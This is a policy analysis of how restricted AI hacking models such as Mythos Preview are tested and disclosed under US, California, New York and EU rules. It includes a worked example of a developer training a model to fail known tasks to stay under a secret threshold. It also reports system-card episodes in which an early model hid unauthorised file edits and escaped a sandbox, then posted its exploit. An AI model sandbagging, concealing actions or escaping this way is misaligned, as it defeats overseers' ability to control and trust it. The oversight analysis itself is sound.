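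Critics of Anthropic's April launch often brought up GPT-2, but OpenAI's fears in 2019 were mostly forecasts, whereas Mythos Preview had already found real flaws in widely used software and written working exploits, and AISI had watched it take over a simulated network. GPT-2's turning out fairly harmless is therefore weak evidence about Mythos. The case is more useful as a warning that a head start can be short. Two students caught up with GPT-2 in six months, and although copying a leading model now takes far more money, several companies have enough.

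### Four points of comparison

| | Bird flu | Cryptography scheme | GPT-2 | Restricted AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the judge independent? | Largely: outside experts, but the research's funder set the agenda | No, but outsiders chose most of the appeal panel | No, OpenAI decided | No, the developer decides, sometimes with the US government |
| Could excluded experts apply for access? | No working system | Rarely necessary, since authors could publish | Yes, by contacting OpenAI | Yes for security work, but no regular route for studying the model itself |
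| Did secrecy have an end date? | No | No fixed date, but a promise of prompt review | No, but OpenAI promised to revisit it in six months | No |
| Did the judge publish reasons? | Yes, including the dissent | Reasons went to authors, where feasible | Yes, in general terms | Partly |

Anthropic and OpenAI do best at handling applications for access. Within months they built a working system for giving dangerous material to people who need it, which the US government could not do for the flu papers. Its weakness is that it serves people who want to use the models for defence but not people who want to check the developers' claims.

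They do worst on independence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. METR has since acknowledged that its criticism could affect its access. A board's decisions would still be subjective. The flu board, NSABB, went from unanimity to a 12–6 split within months, and itself called such assessments "informed but subjective judgments". But an independent board can publish its disagreements. The flu board's reasons show that the dispute was about how deadly the mutated virus was and how soon the research would help.

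The GPT-2 case also suggests a partial answer to the problem of deciding when to stop withholding a model. A developer can't know when a hacking ability will stop being dangerous, but it can set a date to publicly review whether to keep withholding the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, complained in 2019 that OpenAI had no date or plan for final release. That was true, but OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did.

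### Secret methods and secret evidence

In December 2011 the flu board tried to keep a method secret while publishing evidence of the danger. An attacker can use a method, such as a list of mutations, an exploit or a copy of an unrestricted model. Evidence of danger helps people judge what could happen and how likely it is, so that they can prepare. A hospital can decide to replace its old software sooner without having a working exploit, but it needs good reason to believe that such exploits are becoming easy to make.

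The evidence and the method cannot be perfectly separated. Once other laboratories hear that an experiment succeeded, they know it is worth trying, and both flu teams had used well-known techniques. Evidence is also hard to check without the method. People who had only the public summary in December could not have discovered how the ferrets died, the detail that later persuaded most of the board that the danger was smaller than it had seemed.

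Sometimes an agency wants to hide the evidence itself. The US government worried, among other things, that cryptography research would alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes. The NSA could read their messages only as long as they did not know about the weaknesses. An agency that uses software flaws for spying has a similar reason to keep quiet about how easily AI can find them, even when the information would help defenders.

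Results are usually easier to separate from methods for AI models than they were for flu. AISI's report that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs is almost no help to an attacker, whereas a list of unpatched flaws would help a great deal. The need to protect methods therefore justifies withholding much less than everything developers know. It doesn't explain why a developer would leave out how many tests it ran or how often the model or its safeguards failed.

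Readers still have to trust whoever ran the tests, so someone independent has to see both the evidence and the method. AISI did this for Mythos Preview. The public has only OpenAI's own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, whereas in 2011 an outside board had at least read the full flu papers.

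## What becomes of public knowledge when governments classify the tests?

In June 2026 the US government ordered regular, classified tests of the hacking ability of new AI models. Published results could have helped the public check what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their restricted models. About a week after the order, the government reportedly told its civilian testers to stop publishing as well.

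### What the order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create two things.

The departments had to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well a model can attack computers. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The departments can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

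The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose those trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to the model.

The government therefore gets a covered model before the partners do, and the partners get it before the public. Thirty days is an upper limit, so a developer could take part and still give officials only a few days. The order rules out compulsory licensing and, under its last section, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined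 to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

In section 3, "classified" applies only to the benchmarking process. The order doesn't require the government to keep the framework secret or to publish it.

### Reports on Chinese models only

The government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 10 June 2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

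On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two senior White House officials. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

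The center resumed publishing, but only about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July. A joint assessment with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed six days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the center's report on GLM-5.3 to 17 September. In early December, the center's list of publications at NIST included no assessment of an American model published since the halt.

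Some news reports overstated the scope of the halt. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is true only of its research on American models. The center had rarely published that research even before the June instruction. The last separate report on an American model in the list seems to be a joint test with the UK from late 2024, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it early access to their models but, as the Congressional Research Service noted, did not provide for public transparency. The instruction mostly continued existing practice, but it came when the center had much more to report.

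The center does have the evidence, because for the Kimi K3 report it and AISI compared the Chinese model with American ones whose safeguards they had switched off to measure their full ability. The report's text gives average results for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, so American models appear mainly as a comparison for Chinese ones.

The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, citing press reports that the center had stopped publishing findings on whether these models repeat Chinese government propaganda (Khanna, 2026). Trump's AI plan had told the center to study this. Secrecy about hacking tests can hardly explain that omission.

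The center is also in a weak position to insist on publishing. In April a new director left within days, and the next one resigned in July. By November it still had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people quoted in the same story hoped that closeness to the White House would bring the center more money and influence, while others feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

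In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked the public to comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI model improves what a person can do. Anyone can therefore help the center improve its methods, but few people will see the results when it uses them to test the strongest American models.

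### A framework that few people have read

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August, and an official confirmed that the framework was ready (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

On 4 August officials went through the document with invited companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected on X to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

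Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it and talked to Axios. They described these features:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, which means that outsiders cannot download it. It has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework clearly defines neither of those terms.
- During the 30-day review, only some government employees can use the model. They must keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has had access.
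- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single office.
- Open models, which anyone can download, are excluded, and the framework does not restrict them after release.

Nothing in this list would help a hacker. The security rules for the review are reassuring because the government would hold unreleased models that foreign spies would want to steal. The vague definition is much less reassuring. If "state-of-the-art" has no fixed meaning, a model could be covered in August, but an equally strong model might not be covered in December because a better one had come out.

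*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exclusion of open models, a policy choice that deserves public debate. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of the open model GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, but it is undisputed that no developer can recall an open model after releasing it. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached that company, but it could have covered open models from American companies before release, when a warning would still have been useful.

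In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest AI companies while everyone else has to guess. Stan reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. However, Fortune mentions smaller companies at the August meeting, which suggests that not all smaller developers were excluded.

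The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the complete text of the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). On 1 September it sued four government bodies, also seeking the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) describes the value of the records as "measured in weeks". New models were already going through the review, and Congress had until 30 September to decide whether to renew legal protections that GOLD EAGLE, a related government program, depended on.

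The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus received a copy from the group and wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House still does not appear to have published the framework.

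### Why a government might hide its tests

The White House has said little about its reasons, but there is a reasonable case for classifying the tests themselves. Developers who know the tasks in a test can train for them. The usual worry is that this makes a model's score too high, but here a developer might prefer a low score, because a covered model goes through a review and may reach customers later.

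Suppose a test has 40 tasks, a model counts as covered if it solves at least 25% of them, and a new model can solve 12, or 30%. If its developer knew ten of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, the model would solve about 9 of the other 30. Its score would fall to 22.5%, and it would escape the review while being just as dangerous.

Detailed results can also help foreign governments. A report that a model got past one kind of monitoring but set off another would show attackers which defences to avoid. It might also reveal that American testers had missed an attack method that a rival was already using. Developers may also share more if they trust officials to keep it confidential, which matters in a voluntary scheme.

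The last two arguments could explain why the center still reports on Chinese models. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it, so an official report gives a foreign spy agency little it could not find out alone. A report on an unrestricted Mythos 5.2 would give it new information. Chinese companies also have no confidential relationship with the center to protect.

But the center's reports weaken the argument that it must hide American scores to protect its tests. They use ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and describe the simulated company network in some detail. If these tests remain useful after a report on Kimi K3, they would remain useful after one on an OpenAI model. AISI has published scores for named American models on the same network since April, and no one has shown that this helped an attacker. The secret tests under the order may be more sensitive, but that would justify withholding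 those tests, not all of the center's findings on American models.

### Mistakes, refusals and favours

Classified tests are harder to correct. AISI disclosed that its simulated network had no active defenders, but someone relying on the NSA's tests cannot know whether they have the same limitation. The NSA has many skilled people who can check each other's work, but they share an employer and have read the same secret material. The agency also has a conflict of interest because it uses software flaws for spying.

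Jake Taylor, who set up the center at NIST, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) that powerful systems need consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable", because AI is improving faster than people's ability to verify it. Taylor now runs an AI company and may benefit from demand for such checks. He is right that people outside the government can't help improve a test they can't see, but making every task public would let developers train their models for the test.

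Secrecy also makes decisions hard to challenge. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says trusted-partner status is possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A company left out has no published rule to appeal to, as in June, when officials approved OpenAI's customers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that outsiders don't know whether foreign governments qualify.

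Companies that attended the briefings do have an advantage, which supports the coalition's complaint about favouritism. For example, they know that officials want to receive models as close to release as possible, and can plan their launches around that. This may matter little to small developers whose models are too weak to be covered, and Axios's sources expected many such companies to be left out. But a start-up and its investors can't be sure that its models fall below a threshold they have never seen.

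People other than developers also need the rules. The order directs the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Their managers have to decide how much to spend on defence, and a statement that a certain model had crossed the threshold would not teach them how to attack anything.

### Tasks, criteria, results and reasons

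Secrecy is easier to judge when we consider it separately for the tasks in a test, the criteria for judging a model, the results, and the reasons for a decision, though much of the argument over classified testing treats it as a single choice.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks, which lose much of their value once developers know them. Governments can keep the tasks secret and still publish the results. For years NIST has tested face-recognition software on photographs that the developers never see, and has published the error rates of each named product. In July it opened a broader AI testing platform that also relies on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

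Publishing the criteria with an exact threshold could help a developer stay just below it, as in the example of the 40 tasks. But a general description, such as "can take over a defended company network without human help", would be hard to game, and the public would still learn roughly what worries the government. The rules about who decides, how long the review takes and how a company becomes a trusted partner reveal nothing about the tests. The framework contains rules of this kind, and the order never classified them.

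Developers may soon work out the exact threshold even if it is secret, because the order lets them, but not the public, ask whether a model is covered. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and that a developer can estimate its own models' scores fairly well. If it asks about a model that scores 50 and the answer is "no", the threshold is above 50. If it then asks about one that scores 75 and the answer is "yes", the threshold is between 50 and 75. Each answer halves the range, so after five answers the developer knows the threshold to within about 3 points. Developers make many versions of a model, so they could learn a good deal this way, though officials would probably notice if one asked too often.

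Headline results, such as AISI's success rates, are usually safe to publish, but the full record of an attempt may contain a working attack. Officials can often give the reasons for a decision without the dangerous details. For example, they can say that they delayed a model because its safeguards were easy to get round, and leave out the trick that worked.

### How other agencies publish part of a secret

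The US government already tests fighter jets and the guards at nuclear power plants, and decides which software flaws to keep secret for spying. In each case, it publishes some of the information that an enemy would want.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. Each year the director sends a report to Congress and the defence secretary at the same time. If the report is classified, the law requires an unclassified version too. The public version names the weapons and describes their main problems. The 2018 version disclosed, without giving details, that the F-35 fighter still had some cybersecurity weaknesses that testers had found in earlier years. A year later the office counted 873 unresolved deficiencies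 in the aircraft, 13 of them in the most serious category.

These reports reveal a little to enemies, but Congress evidently thinks the public benefit is worth it. They are easy to weaken. In its report for 2021, the office moved some unclassified details into a restricted edition. A law can require an annual report without guaranteeing enough staff to do the tests, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff to 46, about half its earlier size.

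The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock attack on every American nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A trained team with laser weapons tries to get past the guards and reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. If the exercise reveals a weakness, inspectors make sure the plant has temporary protection in place before they leave.

The law requires the commission to report the results to Congress every year in a classified and an unclassified version. The unclassified version gives the number of exercises and how often the attackers "destroyed" a complete set of targets, but not which plants failed or how. The commission also publishes a general description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist, who may be well trained, have help from an insider and use a vehicle bomb. It keeps their number and exact weapons secret. This is close to the compromise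 suggested above for AI models, with a public description of the danger and a secret threshold.

Open rules also help outsiders to criticise the exercises. From 2004 the mock attackers came from Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half of the plants. Critics could see this conflict of interest without knowing any secret tactics.

The third process is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an internal review in which a group of American agencies has decided since about 2010 whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The rules were secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and got a redacted version in 2015. In 2017 the first Trump administration published a full set of rules.

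They name the agencies on the review board and the questions it considers, such as how widely the software is used, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. An agency that disagrees with the board's decision can appeal it to a higher level. Individual flaws and decisions remain secret, and some flaws never reach the board, for example because the government has promised a supplier not to disclose them.

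The published numbers are much less useful than the rules. In early 2025 the public learned that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten that the board had reconsidered after an earlier review. It did not learn how many the government had kept, so it cannot calculate the share disclosed. If agencies reviewed 43 flaws, they disclosed about 91%, the share that the NSA claimed in 2015 to have disclosed over the years, but if they reviewed 390, they disclosed 10%. Congress's intelligence committees receive the fuller figures.

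| Process | What the government publishes | What it withholds | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon weapons tests | A yearly assessment of named weapons and their main problems | Detailed weaknesses and performance figures that would help an enemy | Congress and Pentagon officials |
| Mock attacks on nuclear plants | The number of exercises, how often the attackers won, and a general description of the threat | Which plants failed, the attackers' tactics and their exact strength | Congress, the plant's operator and some cleared officials |
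| Review of software flaws | The rules, the agencies involved and the number of flaws disclosed | The flaws, individual decisions and the number kept secret | The agencies on the board and the intelligence committees |
| AI tests under Executive Order 14409 | The order itself | The tests, the threshold, the results and the framework | Officials, with briefed companies seeing the framework and some developers and researchers the assessments |

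The AI process is the least public of the four. The review of software flaws is the most relevant comparison, because the NSA has a central role in both and the underlying cases are just as sensitive. The government published the rules of that review in 2017 without having to reveal any flaws. The White House could likewise release the AI framework, with a few lines removed if necessary.

The Pentagon's weapons reports are a better guide than the nuclear regulator's to what the government could publish about test results. The regulator gives totals without names, which works because there are dozens of nuclear plants. But so few American companies make models near the threshold that a report of "one covered model in October" would amount to naming it. The Pentagon's test office names the weapons, and its reports show that a government can reveal how serious a problem is without explaining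 how to exploit it.

The Pentagon buys the weapons it tests, so a manufacturer that wants the contract has to accept the tests and the report. AI developers, by contrast, take part in the government's review voluntarily, at least officially, and can sell their models without it. A company that expected an unflattering public report might stop submitting its models, and officials would then know less than they do now. The government's freedom to publish therefore depends partly on what developers will tolerate, unless the law requires them to submit their models for testing or to publish the results themselves.

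## What must a developer publish about a model it does not release to everyone?

California, New York and the European Union all have rules requiring AI developers to publish something about their strongest models. These rules all predate the announcement of Project Glasswing, so nobody designed them for a model that only chosen partners can use.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

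A developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a transparency report by the time it does so. The report has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
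- the other steps it took under its own safety framework.

A system card can serve as the report. A large developer must also publish its framework and follow it. METR points out in its guide to the rules that this makes the framework's commitments legally binding. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

Holding companies to their own commitments favours those that promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which would make it hard for a regulator to prove that a company had broken its promise. The study scored what the companies had written, not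 what they did, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Developers may redact a required document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing the information itself. These rules apply only to documents that the law requires. It doesn't require a list of partners, so a developer that leaves one out doesn't have to explain why.

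The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, the ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one.

### Does access for partners count as deployment?

Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. There is an exception if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. For Mythos Preview, the definition works out as follows:

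1. Mythos Preview was almost certainly a frontier model, though outsiders can't confirm this by calculating how much computing went into it. (Even for its successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*.) Anthropic tested Mythos Preview under the framework it had published to comply with SB 53, so it evidently accepts that the law covers the model.
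2. Third parties received it, since Anthropic gave it to more than 50 organisations in April.
3. They received it for use. They searched their own software for flaws, and once the free credits ran out they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*.
4. The primary purpose was probably not to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, and the program's stated aim was to repair important software.

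Glasswing was therefore most likely a deployment. The exception covers work on the model itself, which does not include defending a bank's network. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the trigger as making a model available to a third party. The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI first released to a small number of approved customers. AISI received Mythos Preview to evaluate it, so its access alone would not have required a report.

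Anthropic could argue otherwise, because it called the release a "limited-release research preview" in its risk report on the model and planned to use what it learned for future models. This argument seems weak for the period after the launch but stronger for the weeks before. Launch partners were already using the model in March, and Anthropic published its system card on 7 April. The report was late if the partners were mainly securing their software in March, but on time if they were mainly trying out the model. Outsiders would need to see the terms of those early trials to know which. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and there seems to be no public ruling on the point.

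A developer does not have to publish a new report for every update. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview that had the same name but did better in AISI's simulations. That version needed a new report only if it was "substantially modified", and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

A developer can avoid the public report by keeping a model to itself. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement. For internal use, California requires only that the developer send a summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office keeps the summary confidential. A company must therefore tell the public more about a model it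 shares with 50 partners than about one it uses only internally.

### Which dangers does the California law cover?

Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition would probably not cover a hospital hack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, but it might cover one in which the criminal starts the model and leaves it to run unsupervised.

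The definition thus leaves out much of the misuse that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's framework is broader and includes cyber offense among the threats the company assesses, but another developer could write one that covers only the threats named in the law.

The rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Unauthorised access counts only if it involves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and results in death or injury. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview on its first day probably did not cause such an incident, because they reportedly used the model through a vendor's systems and nobody is known to have been harmed.

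A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts as an incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's system card describes a possible case. During internal testing, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the files' change history. The public can't find out whether Anthropic also reported this to California, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's first yearly summary of incidents, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised.

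### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, according to the professional-services network GGI. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

A developer that follows this chapter sends its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might organise its framework. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive details. The European system therefore mainly closes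 the information gap between the developer and the regulator.

The model report is due when the developer places a model on the EU market. Under the Act, this means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying the model to a single partner company in Germany would probably count.

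Anthropic did not name the more than 40 organisations it admitted to Glasswing besides the launch partners, so nobody outside the program can tell whether it had such a partner in April or whether the law required a report. The system card names Anthropic's Irish company as the provider of its general-purpose models in Europe, but that may be standard wording and doesn't show that Anthropic offered this model there.

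The Commission's public statements didn't settle what a developer must publish. In April its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that Anthropic had an obligation to assess and reduce risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe" (Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*, 2026, citing Reuters). Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said the Commission was in contact with Anthropic and assessing possible implications (AllMind's *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*). Regnier's remark suggests that a developer must manage risks before it sells a model in Europe, but he did not say it must publish anything.

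The Commission also had little power to insist that spring, because it could enforce the rules on new models only from August 2026, according to guidance quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. The position is clearer for the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two configurations of one model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and published a single system card for both, so readers also learned something about the restricted Mythos 5.

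### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 launches. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's text copies California's definition of "deploy" word for word, along with most of the rules on transparency reports and redactions. A program like Glasswing would therefore probably count as deployment in New York too. The Act covers models that operate at least partly in the state, where JPMorganChase, a Glasswing partner, has its headquarters.

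The most important differences from California are these:

- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred.
- Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.
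- A large developer must file a statement that identifies its main owners and gives contact details. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed.
- The new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements when it writes regulations.

The last difference may matter most for restricted models. The legislature did not require information about partners or misuse, but the office could try to require it by regulation, without a new law. A developer might then challenge the regulation in court.

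### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law has not overridden either state's rules so far. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law. Executive Order 14409 doesn't replace the state rules either, since its testing scheme is voluntary.

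One of two proposals in Congress to override state AI laws is a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would block some of those laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes it as covering state laws "targeting the development of AI models". California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, so a court might decide that the ban does not cover that requirement. The draft would also make large developers disclose catastrophic risks, so the public would not necessarily end up with less information.

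The second proposal came from Senate negotiators in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In late October the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). Any bill Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

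SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. In principle, an agreement to supply Mythos to an intelligence agency could therefore keep some information out of a transparency report.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

The summaries that California requires would fit on a few pages, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has at least 245. Anthropic says this was its first card for a model that it did not put on general sale, and that it considered documenting the model important anyway. Even if the law required a report, Anthropic published far more than the minimum.

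Some of the detail Anthropic published about Mythos Preview makes the model look less impressive. In one test, Anthropic gave it 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser, with five attempts per group, and asked it to turn a crash into a working attack. Almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which an attacker would normally have to escape. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. But a reader who saw only the success rate might have thought the model could exploit almost any crash.

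The card also reports behaviour that reflects badly on the model. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher running the test, and it succeeded. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model yet but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models, because people would trust such a capable model with more.

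The section on hacking gives less detail about who did the testing. It reports that outside testers found the model could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial network or find a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. It does not name the testers, so a reader who doubted the results would not know whom to ask. California's law allows this because it requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

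Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic therefore made its most important safety decision of the spring outside that policy, and a regulator could hardly have used it to force the same choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that little would reliably compel the next developer to show similar restraint. It cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards called for by OpenAI's own "high" cybersecurity rating of the model.

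### What Glasswing reports have appeared?

Anthropic has published several updates on Glasswing, with much more information about how many flaws the program found than about how it works. In May, the company promised a fuller account of its partners' findings once users had widely installed the patches, but that account does not seem to have appeared.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has broken its promise, because the company set no date and did not define "widely". It can always reply that too few users have installed the patches. The public ledger is no substitute because it omits the partners' own products.

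The table compares what the rules require with what Anthropic has published.

| Information | What has to become public | What goes only to officials | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of risk tests | Summaries in California, and in New York from 2027; in the EU, summaries where necessary | A fuller report to the AI Office, if the model is on the EU market | The full system card |
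| Serious incidents | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York | Reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Several episodes involving early versions of Mythos Preview |
| Partners' names | Nothing | Nothing in the state laws | The launch partners, but not most of the roughly 200 organisations in the program |
| How it selects partners | Only general restrictions on use | Nothing in the state laws | General reasons for Glasswing, and detailed conditions for some newer access tiers |
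| Suspected misuse by partners | Nothing | In the states, only cases serious enough to be critical incidents | How the monitoring works, but no counts |
| False alarms and failed searches | Nothing specific | Nothing specific in the state laws | Accuracy figures for some open-source findings |

The gap on misuse exists partly because California requires the transparency report at launch, before most partners have had a chance to misuse the model, and requires an update only if the developer substantially modifies the model.

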